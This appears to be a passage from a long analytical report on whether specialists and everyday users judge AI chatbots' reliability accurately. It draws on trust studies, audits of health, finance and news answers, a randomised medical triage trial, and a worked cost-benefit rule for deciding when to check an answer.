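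Everyone in METR's latest experiment used AI, which avoided the problem of people refusing to work without it. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training AI models run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. This pilot covered a single task and can't show how either group would have done without AI. But it suggests that opinions practitioners formed using a model from early 2026 could be well out of date by November.

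### Biases in both directions

Several biases make chatbots look worse in specialists' accounts than they are in ordinary use. Specialists tend to test them on harder questions than they would ask at work, or to leave out information they would normally supply. Villa, for example, was responding to an online argument in which someone had deliberately withheld the relevant legal distinction from a model to see whether it would infer it. This is a fair test of what the model can work out alone, but a poor guide to how useful it would be to a lawyer who stated the distinction.

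Errors are also easier to remember than correct answers. A chatbot inventing a memory effect makes a better story than one accurately summarizing a paper on poetry workshops. Suppose a chatbot gives a specialist 100 answers and five are wrong. If the specialist remembers all five errors but only one in ten of the correct answers, about a third of the remembered answers will be wrong.

Some people still judge chatbots by an old or free version. Illingworth's main complaint changed from invented findings to exaggerated ones in about seven months, and someone who gave up on chatbots in April would have missed the change. Skycak writes that AI coding tools do badly on unusual logic, but the post gives no date or model, so a reader can't tell whether this is still true.

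Professional interest can bias these reports for or against chatbots. A lawyer whose work a chatbot might replace has a reason to dwell on its failures, and Villa thinks lawyers are too quick to see their own way of working as the only right one. Stack Overflow, which publishes survey results, also sells technical knowledge to AI developers as a way to improve performance and trust, so it benefits if people find AI promising but in need of reliable sources. Illingworth's post advertises a book about when to leave AI alone. These interests don't make the evidence false, and survey answers are still worth reading when the company's summary of them is misleading.

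Enthusiasm can lead people to overstate what they gain from AI. In METR's survey, people who used AI more reported larger gains. They may benefit more, but people who believe in a tool also have a reason to use it more and to overlook the time they spend on it. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who may judge the value of the work more impartially. They may also see problems that developers don't. In Atlassian's survey, engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI's output.

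## Who notices the errors

A specialist who has caught a chatbot making mistakes in one field still has to decide how far to trust it in others. An everyday user has to make the same decision, often without having caught any mistakes. Neither can directly observe how often the chatbot is wrong on the questions that matter to them.

### Gell-Mann amnesia

In a speech about speculation in the media, the novelist Michael Crichton (2002) described how readers can misjudge a newspaper's reliability. A reader sees that an article on a subject he knows well is full of errors, sometimes with cause and effect reversed. He then turns the page and trusts the report on international affairs, as if the paper were more accurate about distant countries than about his own subject. Crichton called this Gell-Mann amnesia because he had once discussed it with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann and, he admitted,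 because a famous name would make the idea seem more important.

Crichton offered the effect as an anecdote. He cited no study of newspaper readers, and had promised at the start of the speech to give his views "without any factual support". He argued that people are less trusting elsewhere. They soon stop believing an acquaintance who keeps lying to them, and courts have a maxim that a witness who is false in one thing is false in everything.

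Nielsen, in *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia*, applies the idea to chatbots. A user is exasperated by one answer, then opens a new chat and believes the next, even though the product carries a warning that it can make mistakes.

Whether this is unreasonable depends on how much a chatbot's errors in one field indicate about its reliability in another. *Gell-Mann checks*, a blog post, argues that errors in one part of a mind are evidence about the rest only if the mind treats every part the same way. The writer's philosophy teacher misunderstood nuclear power but had never claimed to be a generalist, so the mistake was weak evidence about the philosophy lessons. A newspaper claims to cover every subject with the same rigour, so its errors on one subject are stronger evidence about the others.

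A chatbot's errors in one field are some evidence of how reliable it is in others. The same network answers every question, so a habit of guessing instead of abstaining is likely to affect every field. But how often the model lacks the answer depends on how much people have written about the field and whether developers could train the model on checkable answers. A lawyer who catches a chatbot inventing a case learns that it sometimes makes things up, but not how often it does so in botany.

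The mathematician John D. Cook, in *Gell-Mann amnesia and its opposite*, describes a podcast that was mostly right about statistical matters he had looked into, which made him expect it to be more accurate on other subjects too. The inference is reasonable for a podcast whose makers check their facts, but riskier for a chatbot. Programming is heavily documented and easy to check, so a programmer impressed by a chatbot's code may expect too much of its advice on the procedural rules of a local court.

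Crichton also assumed that experts' complaints about the press are fair. *Is the Gell-Mann effect overrated?*, a post by a biomedical researcher, gives a counterexample. A scientist complained about headlines that attributed early rising to Neanderthal genes, because the gene variants explain only a little of the variation in when people sleep. But the title of the scientist's own talk, which asked whether Neanderthals were keeping him up at night, was just as exaggerated and got the direction of the effect wrong. The post doesn't dismiss all such complaints, and cites a 2015 study in which scientists reported most kinds of inaccuracy in roughly a third of press articles.

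### Can non-specialists tell right answers from wrong ones?

Crichton's reader noticed the errors in one article. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether people without expertise could notice a model's errors. They showed 122 Americans questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Some questions were multiple-choice, ranging from high school to professional exam level, and others were trivia.

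The researchers also extracted the model's confidence from its internal probabilities, which users don't normally see. They compared how well the model's confidence and the participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

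| Model and type of question | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of participants' estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, multiple-choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple-choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The participants did only slightly better than chance. The models had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations didn't convey it. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy, partly because the researchers had included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only 55 and 50 percent right.

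In a second set of experiments, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at judging whether it was correct. The AUC for that judgment was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". An essay in Scientific American uses the word "epistemia" for the underlying mistake of taking plausible language as a sign of truth.

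Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the model's answers, and agreed with it 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent of the time. Web access might not have helped them much, since skilled outsiders did badly on GPQA even with a search engine.

Medical advice is a more worrying case. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, answer patients' questions that doctors had already answered online. Four physicians graded the accuracy of the model's answers. Lay readers then judged answers from both GPT-3 and the doctors without knowing who had written them. They called 95 percent of GPT-3's high-accuracy answers valid, compared with 87 percent of its low-accuracy answers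 and 81 percent of the doctors' answers. The difference between the low-accuracy answers and the doctors' was not statistically significant. Readers were also about as willing to follow the low-accuracy advice as the doctors' advice.

One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. This sounds suitably cautious, and only someone who knows what causes the condition would notice the error.

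The study probably exaggerates how gullible the readers were. The low-accuracy group included answers that most of the physicians had marked "maybe", so not all of its answers were plainly wrong. Three of the four physicians also graded the doctors' answers. They knew which answers were GPT-3's and rated those significantly lower than the doctors'. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source, found no significant difference in accuracy. So some of the answers that lay readers seemed wrong to accept may have been about as good as the doctors'.

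These experiments used models that are now obsolete, so their error rates are out of date. But there is little reason to expect lay readers to spot a newer model's errors more easily. Knowing a lot about AI isn't enough, either. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that a book about how AI reshapes reality contained several invented or misattributed quotes, and that a reporter who covered AI lost a job for publishing quotes that an AI had made up. An invented quote can sound just like the speaker, so the only way to catch it is to look for the original. Axios also cites a March 2026 paper that found service workers failed to check AI's output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

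### Does distrust spread to other fields?

A direct test of Gell-Mann amnesia would have specialists find a chat model's errors in their own field, then measure how much they trust the model in another field. No such experiment seems to have appeared as of 2026, but a few studies come close.

The closest evidence comes from *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), which used a betting game with a simulated AI. Participants saw 60 questions, each with the AI's answer and a percentage showing its confidence. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision and then found out. The percentages were normally a good guide, but for some participants the AI gave five wrong answers with high confidence near the start. They went on to bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group.

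In another version, the questions covered both mathematics and trivia, and the confident errors occurred in only one of them. Bets fell by 0.94 cents for that subject and by 0.53 cents for the other, so more than half of the distrust carried over, the opposite of what amnesia would predict. But participants learned of every error and lost money on it, whereas a chatbot user may never learn that an answer was wrong. The questions also had fictional premises, so nobody could draw on expertise, and the session averaged about seven minutes.

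People seem to generalise much less from a single answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them its answer to a different question and let them revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They were more likely to revise it after a wrong answer than after a right one.

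Crichton might have called this amnesia, but it could also be a sensible belief that ability in one subject is weak evidence of ability in another. When people did generalise, they sometimes erred in the same direction as in Cook's example. People who saw the open model Llama 2 answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it got wrong.

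Surveys are consistent with both forgetting and caution. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49 percent of participants said that experiencing hallucinations had not changed their trust in language models, 20 percent reported a minor decrease and 31 percent a significant loss. One participant said they would never trust ChatGPT on important, complex questions, especially in unfamiliar areas, which is the reverse of what Crichton described. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that, on every topic, regular users were more likely than others to trust the models' answers. This could be because most errors go unnoticed, or because people who trust chatbots use them more.

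The kind of error may also matter. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) showed current and expecting parents some useless answers from a parenting chatbot. In their hypothetical example, a parent asks which car seat to buy. One useless answer explains where in the car to install the seat, and another recommends baby food. Stranger answers, like the one about baby food, reduced trust by 75 percent more, even though other parents had rated both kinds equally useless. Afterwards, 39 percent of those who had seen the stranger answers chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of the others.

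Dreyfuss and Raux think people judge AI as they would a person, taking a bizarre or elementary mistake as a sign of low ability overall. So when a chatbot gets wrong something every trainee knows, a specialist such as a tax adviser may conclude that it is incompetent at everything, even though models often fail at easy tasks and succeed at hard ones.

A newer experiment gives less support to this idea. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool drawing ten diagrams, then asked how much they would pay to use it for a chance at a 50-cent reward. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on the easiest diagrams lowered bids by about a cent more than errors on the hardest, a difference that was not statistically significant.

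### Does it err as much in your field as in mine?

A specialist who remembers a chatbot's many errors in law might assume that it makes as many in medicine. This can be badly wrong even if the model is equally good at both, because specialists and everyday users tend to ask different questions.

Suppose, with invented figures, that in every field a model gets 3 percent of routine questions and 30 percent of deep questions wrong. If d is the share of a person's questions that are deep, the error rate that person meets is

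error rate = 3% × (1 − d) + 30% × d

If 70 percent of a specialist's questions are deep, 21.9 percent of the answers will be wrong, compared with 4.35 percent for an everyday user who asks deep questions 5 percent of the time. If the everyday user notices only one in ten of those errors, the error rate will appear to be about 0.4 percent, or one error in 230 answers.

The specialist's estimate of the everyday error rate, 22 percent, is five times too high, and the user's estimate, 0.4 percent, is ten times too low. Their estimates could differ by a factor of about 50 even if both described their own experience accurately.

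How wrong the specialist is depends heavily on the assumption that everyday users ask few deep questions. The table changes only that number.

| Deep share of everyday user's questions | True error rate | Rate the user notices | Specialist's 21.9% is too high by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 4.4% | 0.4% | 5.0 |
| 20% | 8.4% | 0.8% | 2.6 |
| 40% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 1.6 |
| 70% | 21.9% | 2.2% | 1.0 |

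The higher figures are plausible. A patient who asks whether two prescriptions are safe together, given a particular kidney condition, may consider this an ordinary question. For someone who asks many such questions, the specialist's warning is about right. In every row, users' impression of the error rate is a tenth of the actual rate, because they count only the errors they notice.

The tenfold gap between routine and deep questions may also be too large. In the 2023 *Head-to-Tail* tests, counting only the trivia questions it answered, GPT-4 got about 37 percent wrong for the most popular subjects and 46 percent wrong for the least popular. If those rates replaced 3 and 30 percent, the specialist would see an error rate of 43 percent and the everyday user 37 percent, so expecting the same rate for both would be a fairly good guess.

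Specialists can improve their estimate of a chatbot's reliability by asking it what an outsider would ask about their field and counting those errors separately. For instance, an accountant could try the questions that clients send by email. The results still won't show whether the chatbot is equally reliable on routine questions in another field.

### Signals that might help users

Everyday users can check a citation without knowing the subject, but they have to open it, and even specialists often don't. Most of the scientists who graded answers about their own papers found invented citation details only with a checklist, which suggests that a reminder to check can help. Illingworth's main complaint is now overstated findings, which users can catch only by reading and understanding the source.

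A model's stated confidence can help if it is accurate. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin some explanations with "I am not sure" and others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and participants adjusted their estimates accordingly. In the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. People who know that an answer is doubtful may still not know the right one, so the signal is most useful to someone who can look elsewhere or ask a specialist.

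It is difficult to get a chatbot to state its confidence accurately. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which four language models and a group of people predicted how well they would do on tasks such as trivia questions and forecasts of football games. Both the models and the people tended to overestimate their performance. Misleading confidence can also make people worse at judging later answers. In the betting game, people who had seen five confident errors judged later answers correctly 78 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the control group, even though the confidence scores had become reliable again.

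General warnings have had mixed results. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) varied the position of disclaimers on passages of advice and found no significant difference in how much readers said the disclaimer had influenced them. Readers trusted medical and wellness passages most, rating them 4.15 on average, compared with 3.85 for finance. But *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found in experiments with a medical setting that explicit warnings about AI's errors and biases made people less likely to adopt those biases. Even so, users can't identify which answers are wrong from a general warning.

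When a model abstains, there is no error for the user to notice. On AA-Omniscience's questions, a user who again notices one error in ten would miss between four and five errors per 100 questions with Gemini 4 Carbon, which often abstains, and about 20 with Claude Fable 5.1, which guesses more. But Gemini 4 Carbon also gives about nine fewer correct answers per 100 questions.

A model also has to abstain on the right questions. The small model that Cheang and colleagues trained to abstain still answered most of the questions that led to errors of association. Those errors were most common for famous subjects, which everyday users probably ask about more often than obscure ones.

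## Whether breadth is enough for everyday use

People may be better off asking a chatbot even if they miss some of its errors. A parent can't call a paediatrician about every mild fever, and few tenants would pay a lawyer to answer one question about a deposit. Without a chatbot, they would search the web, ask a friend or go without an answer. If the chatbot's answer is usually better than that, they may not mind much that a specialist could find fault with it.

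Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, proposed in 2023 that people should judge AI against the "best available human", meaning the best person who could actually help at that time and place. By this standard, getting a fairly good answer now is better than waiting until March for an appointment with a specialist.

The standard also makes an error rate hard to interpret on its own. A chatbot that is wrong a fifth of the time is an improvement for someone whose web searches mislead them a third of the time, but probably worse for someone who can ask a sister who is a nurse. Many people have nobody to ask. Only about 9 percent of adults in Britain get regulated financial advice, according to 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026). Some of the seven medical professionals and trainees interviewed for *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues,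 2025) said that patients often wait for care and want reassurance about minor symptoms in the meantime.

Broad knowledge is enough for everyday use only if people mostly ask about things that chat models know well, and the answers are at least as useful as what they would have found without a chatbot.

### What people ask about

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues at OpenAI and Harvard used software to sort messages from consumer accounts into 24 topics. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the study drew on 1.5 million conversations, at a time when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. Practical guidance made up 28.3 percent of messages, writing 28.1 percent and seeking information 21.3 percent.

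Much of this supports the argument that breadth is enough. About two thirds of the writing messages asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarise text that the user had supplied, so the model needed little specialist knowledge. The user could usually judge the result, except perhaps for a translation into a language they couldn't read. Tutoring and teaching made up 10.2 percent of all messages. Most school subjects are very well documented, although learners have difficulty noticing mistakes.

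Health, fitness, beauty and self-care together made up 5.7 percent of messages, and cooking 0.9 percent. The study has no category for law or money, so questions about a will or a pension are scattered among other topics and the study can't show how common they are. The categories also don't show how difficult a question is, since "How much water should I drink?" and "Can I take these two drugs with one kidney?" would both count as health.

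A small share of messages can still affect a lot of people. Users were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the title of UNU's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. That is about 25 a week per user, and one or two of those would be about health, fitness, beauty or self-care if everyone asked about them equally often. UNU reports that the share of messages seeking information grew from 14 to 24 percent, while the share for writing fell. People were therefore relying more on the model's knowledge and less on its ability to improve text they already had.

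Newer surveys suggest that questions about money are common too. In a survey of 4,000 Americans by the data company JD Power, 40 percent had used AI to help manage their finances in the previous three months, according to WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) cites a survey published in April 2026 by the accounting firm EY, in which 49 percent of respondents had used AI to help with saving or investing in the previous six months. These surveys count people while the ChatGPT study counts messages, so a topic can make up a small share of messages and still matter to nearly half of users. Most everyday questions do seem low-stakes, but many users will regularly ask high-stakes ones.

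### How professionals grade the answers

Four audits of everyday answers have produced alarming and widely reported figures. *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026), published in the journal *BMJ Open*, reports that a fifth of health answers are "highly problematic". Mingole and colleagues report that chatbots fail nearly 24 percent of health queries. In *Artificial Authority* (2026), Saturn, a British company that sells AI to financial advice firms, reports mistakes in 57 percent of answers about money. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, audited news answers with the BBC and found significant problems in 45 percent (EBU, 2025).

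| Audit | Chatbots | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health, *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta AI, February 2025 | 50 for each chatbot, designed to draw out bad advice | Advice that could plausibly lead a lay user to ineffective treatment or harm | 50%, including 20% "highly problematic" |
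| Health, Mingole and colleagues | Mostly Gemini 1.5 Pro, plus two ChatGPT models and Llama 3, autumn 2024 | 212 contest entries, with prizes for the best answers and one for the most harmful | A physician's score below 3 for validity, on a scale from 0 to 5 | 23.8% |
| Money, Saturn | 17 current models, including free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, 2026 | 121 on personal finance, each asked five times | Any required figure, rule, warning or deadline missing or wrong | 57% |
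| News, EBU | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, mid-2025 | Common news questions, over 3,000 answers | At least one significant issue, for instance with accuracy, sourcing or context | 45% |

The *BMJ Open* figures are a poor estimate of how often chatbots answer ordinary health questions badly. The researchers wrote prompts that resembled common queries but would push a chatbot towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. Open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. The rest came from prompts with a fixed set of possible answers.

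The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. People write a huge amount about diets, so a lack of documents can't explain the errors on nutrition. Much of that writing is wrong, and a chatbot may be repeating a common mistake, as early models did with the myth of learning styles. The chatbots declined to answer only two of the 250 prompts, and both refusals came from Meta AI.

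Mingole and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by letting 34 university students and staff ask about real or imagined health concerns. However, about a third of the entries were from people posing as medical professionals. A $1,000 prize for the most harmful answer also gave contestants a reason to look for failures, but there were prizes for good answers too, so the direction of the bias is unclear. One physician graded each answer. GPT-4o passed on 22 of 26 answers (84.6 percent), but with so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66 to 94 percent.

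The physicians gave 32.7 percent of the answers a harm score of 3 or more but failed only 23.8 percent on validity, so at least 8.9 percent passed as accurate despite a fairly high harm score. Penn State's press release, *Calling Doctor GPT*, puts the chatbots' error rate at roughly double that of human physicians. No physicians answered the contest's questions, so the contest itself doesn't support that comparison.

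Other gradings of chatbots' answers to patients' questions vary widely. Draelos and colleagues had four chatbots answer patients' medical questions. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that the share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6 percent for Claude to 43.2 percent for Llama, and the share of unsafe answers from 5 to 13 percent. One of the four was GPT-4o, so these results are also for models that developers have since replaced.

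Results are better when the questions are common and nobody is trying to provoke mistakes. In *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT and gemini responses to patient-oriented questions*, Yilmaz Bozok, Acar and colleagues (2026) took 40 frequently asked questions about breast cancer from Turkish websites and put them to ChatGPT and Gemini in August 2025. Four surgeons graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them, and gave ChatGPT a median score of 4.75 out of 5 for scientific accuracy and Gemini 4.25.

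A newer test asked each of four chatbots 11 questions about an injury to the cartilage and ligaments of the wrist. According to *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, graders found inaccurate or misleading statements in four of Copilot's answers and four of Gemini 3.5 Flash's, but in none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. They judged none of the 44 answers potentially harmful. Eleven answers without an error are encouraging but weak evidence of reliability, since a chatbot that was wrong 20 percent of the time would still answer all 11 without an error about 9 percent of the time.

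### Incomplete answers about money

Saturn's test covers the newest models and has the worst results. It included questions on subjects such as debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax, though Saturn doesn't explain in its published summary how it chose the questions. On the hardest ones, which combined several tax rules and required precise figures, models were right only 12 percent of the time. Even on general questions that needed no calculation, accuracy averaged 54 percent.

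The grading standard partly explains this, because an answer failed if it lacked a single required point. As with the legal research tools, small error rates add up over a whole answer. A model with a 92 percent chance of getting each of eight points right would pass only 51 percent of the time. Randall reports that incomplete answers of various kinds made up over 55 percent of the failures, invented rules 6.1 percent, and outdated guidance 2.3 percent. On those figures, an invented rule was the recorded fault in only about 3.5 percent of all answers.

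The omissions still matter, because leaving out a deadline can do as much harm as getting it wrong and is harder to notice. The invented rules were also serious. One model told borrowers that they could stop repaying a student loan if they moved abroad. 金融界 reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 got a pension rule wrong in a way that could have left the user with a £17,500 tax bill.

Paid models still failed 49 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for free ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning switched on, failed 39 percent of the time overall and 67 percent on hard questions. People who can't afford an adviser are probably also less likely to pay for a chatbot, so those with the strongest case for using AI under Mollick's standard tend to get the least accurate models.

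Saturn would benefit if people concluded that consumers need advisers equipped with specialised software. The company's test also doesn't show whether the chatbots are worse than the alternatives, because neither advisers nor members of the public using a search engine answered the questions under the same rules. But most of the questions are ones ordinary people face, and a model that leaves out a required point almost half the time on easy questions isn't yet as reliable on common material as the B+ picture implies.

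### News and the source one click away

The broadcasters' audit is the fairest of the four in its choice of questions. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries asked the chatbots common questions about the news, such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?" (an example from DW). The work took place in June and July 2025, according to a toolkit from the EBU and BBC. The journalists graded the answers themselves and found major accuracy problems in 20 percent and serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31 percent.

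Gemini had significant issues in 76 percent of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing, according to The Sofia Globe's *Study*. If the four chatbots answered the same number of questions, the average for the other three was about 35 percent. A February 2025 BBC audit found significant issues in more than half of the answers, so there was some improvement. Broadcasters have an interest in the result because chatbots compete with them for readers, and poor attribution may matter more to a journalist than to someone who just wants to know what happened. These are weaker reasons to discount the major accuracy problems found in 20 percent of answers.

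More recent checks suggest that these problems persist. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online. Some repeated the misinformation even after the charity had published corrections. The test was deliberately hard, but users ask chatbots about rumours because they don't know whether the rumours are true. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six commercial chatbots, found that they performed worse in Hindi and relied heavily on English sources, even for news from regions where people mostly read other languages.

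The argument from the best available alternative is also weakest for news. A patient may have to wait weeks to see a neurologist, but anyone who can open a chatbot can also open a news site, where a professional has already written an answer. Saving two minutes doesn't justify relying on a summary that is wrong a fifth of the time, unless the reader wouldn't have looked at the news at all.

### The Oxford trial

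People ask for health advice to decide what to do, but an audit grades only the text of the answer. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested these decisions in a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the public. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and each participant had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use, which for most people was a search engine.

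| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models given the scenario directly (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

eWeek summed up the result as people with chatbots doing worse than people "just using Google". This is right for naming a condition. On the choice of what to do, which matters more to a patient, there was no significant difference between the groups.

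The models clearly had enough medical knowledge to name the conditions, since they did so almost every time when given the whole scenario. But in conversation, participants often left out symptoms that a doctor would have asked about, and the models mentioned a relevant condition only around two thirds of the time. The models also tended to mention other conditions, and participants lacked the knowledge to choose among them. Participants did not include about half of the relevant suggestions in their final answers. In one case, two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

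Two results from the contest at Penn State fit this explanation. The shortest prompts, of 50 to 60 characters, had a median validity score of 2, compared with 4 for prompts of 60 to 250 characters, perhaps because they gave the model too little to work with. Access to more medical knowledge also did not help. When Mingole and colleagues let the models search a library of textbooks and clinical guidelines, judges preferred the plain Gemini answer in 136 of 140 cases. A crude search method may explain this. The physicists' panel, in contrast, found that the best system was one that used a curated library.

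Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3 percent of the time. A patient who described every symptom perfectly would therefore still often have received poor advice about how urgently to act. Deciding on urgency requires judging risks, which is closer to what specialists mean by depth than naming a disease is.

The trial has several limits. It used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, as MAI-DxO does when it questions its simulated patients. The participants were acting out a scenario, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or panic. Most importantly for Mollick's standard, everyone in the control group could use the internet, so the trial shows that these chatbots were no better than what people already had at home, but not whether they would help someone without those resources.

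### Evidence that people benefit

The best-known comparison in favour of chatbots is a 2023 study of patients' questions on a public internet forum, where volunteer doctors had already replied. Those replies are close to the best human help available to someone who has no doctor to call. Harvard Health's *Can AI answer medical questions better than your doctor?* reports that health professionals rated 78 percent of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22 percent of the doctors'. They rated 45 percent of ChatGPT's answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6 percent of the doctors'. But ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the doctors' 52, and the researchers did not test whether the information was accurate or whether it improved anyone's health.

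Some people report much larger benefits. eWeek describes users whose chatbots spotted blood clots, gallbladder trouble and a rare condition that 17 doctors had missed, though it calls some of this hard to believe. Even if every story is true, people whose chatbots were wrong are less likely to share the experience, so the stories can't show how often chatbots help.

In JD Power's survey, more than a third of people who had used AI for their finances said its advice helped them make smarter decisions, and about the same share found their bank's advice helpful. That is a modest endorsement, and users' satisfaction is weak evidence because they notice so few errors. Still, a bank has its own products to sell, and a free source that seems about as helpful has some value.

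Breadth is more likely to be enough for tasks where the user can see whether the answer worked. Sarah Coles, head of personal finance at the investment company AJ Bell, told reporters that chatbots can be useful for budgeting, basic research and finding where someone spends too much. A user can check a budget against their own bank statements. Coles also said that some advisers had heard from clients who had followed strange suggestions from AI and wanted to know whether doing so had caused damage. Those clients had used the chatbot even though they could have asked an adviser first.

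### When to check an answer

Whether a fairly good answer is good enough depends on what a mistake would cost and how easily the user could catch it. If p is the chance that the answer contains a harmful error, C is what that error would cost and k is the cost of checking, it makes sense to rely on the answer without checking when

p × C < k

Users rarely know p, the chance of an error, and they tend to guess too low because they miss most errors. It is easier to work out the break-even chance, k / C, and ask whether the chatbot makes errors less often than that. The figures below are invented except those that come from a test.

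Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a pasta recipe. A ruined dinner would waste £15 of ingredients and time. Comparing the recipe with one from a cookbook takes three minutes, which costs £1 if the cook's time is worth £20 an hour. The break-even chance of a ruined dinner is therefore 1 in 15, or about 7 percent. If one recipe in 50 ruins dinner, the expected loss is 30p, so checking isn't worthwhile. But if a guest has a severe nut allergy, a mistake could be as bad as losing £50,000 or more. The break-even chance then falls to 1 in 50,000 or lower, and the cook should check the pesto label for nuts.

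Suppose a mistake on one tax return question would cost £1,000 in tax and penalties, and reading the official guidance takes 15 minutes, worth £5. Checking is then worthwhile if the chance of that mistake is above 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 failed 39 percent of the time in Saturn's test. Most of those failures might cost nothing, but if only one in 20 were that serious, the chance of an expensive mistake would be about 2 percent. The expected loss would be £20, four times the cost of checking. For a question like the pension one, where a mistake could cost £17,500, the same chance gives an expected loss of £350, enough to justify paying an accountant £150.

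This assumes that checking always catches the error. If it catches only a share r of errors, it is worthwhile when p × C × r is greater than k. A taxpayer who reads the guidance will probably notice a wrong rate, but may not notice that the chatbot left out a relief described on another page. If the taxpayer would catch only one error in five, reading the guidance saves an expected £4 and costs £5. An accountant would catch far more, so the risk of omissions is a reason to pay one rather than check the answer alone. A chatbot can also reduce the cost of a check, for instance by naming the relevant form or drafting a question for the accountant.

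The rule fails when nobody is available to check. The cost of checking is then effectively unlimited, so people following the rule would rely on any answer, however doubtful. They can instead choose not to act on it. If B is the benefit of acting on a correct answer, acting is better than doing nothing when (1 − p) × B is greater than p × C. For example, a borrower who reads that moving abroad cancels student loan repayments might save £1,000 if this is true and face £3,000 in arrears and charges if it is false. Stopping the payments makes sense only if the chance of an error is below 25 percent, and a borrower who cannot judge that chance should keep paying.

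For the same reason, the two people with symptoms of a brain bleed should not have trusted their answers equally. Going to hospital for a harmless headache wastes an evening, so advice to seek emergency care can be worth following even if it is probably wrong, but advice to lie down in a dark room should be followed only if it is almost certainly right.
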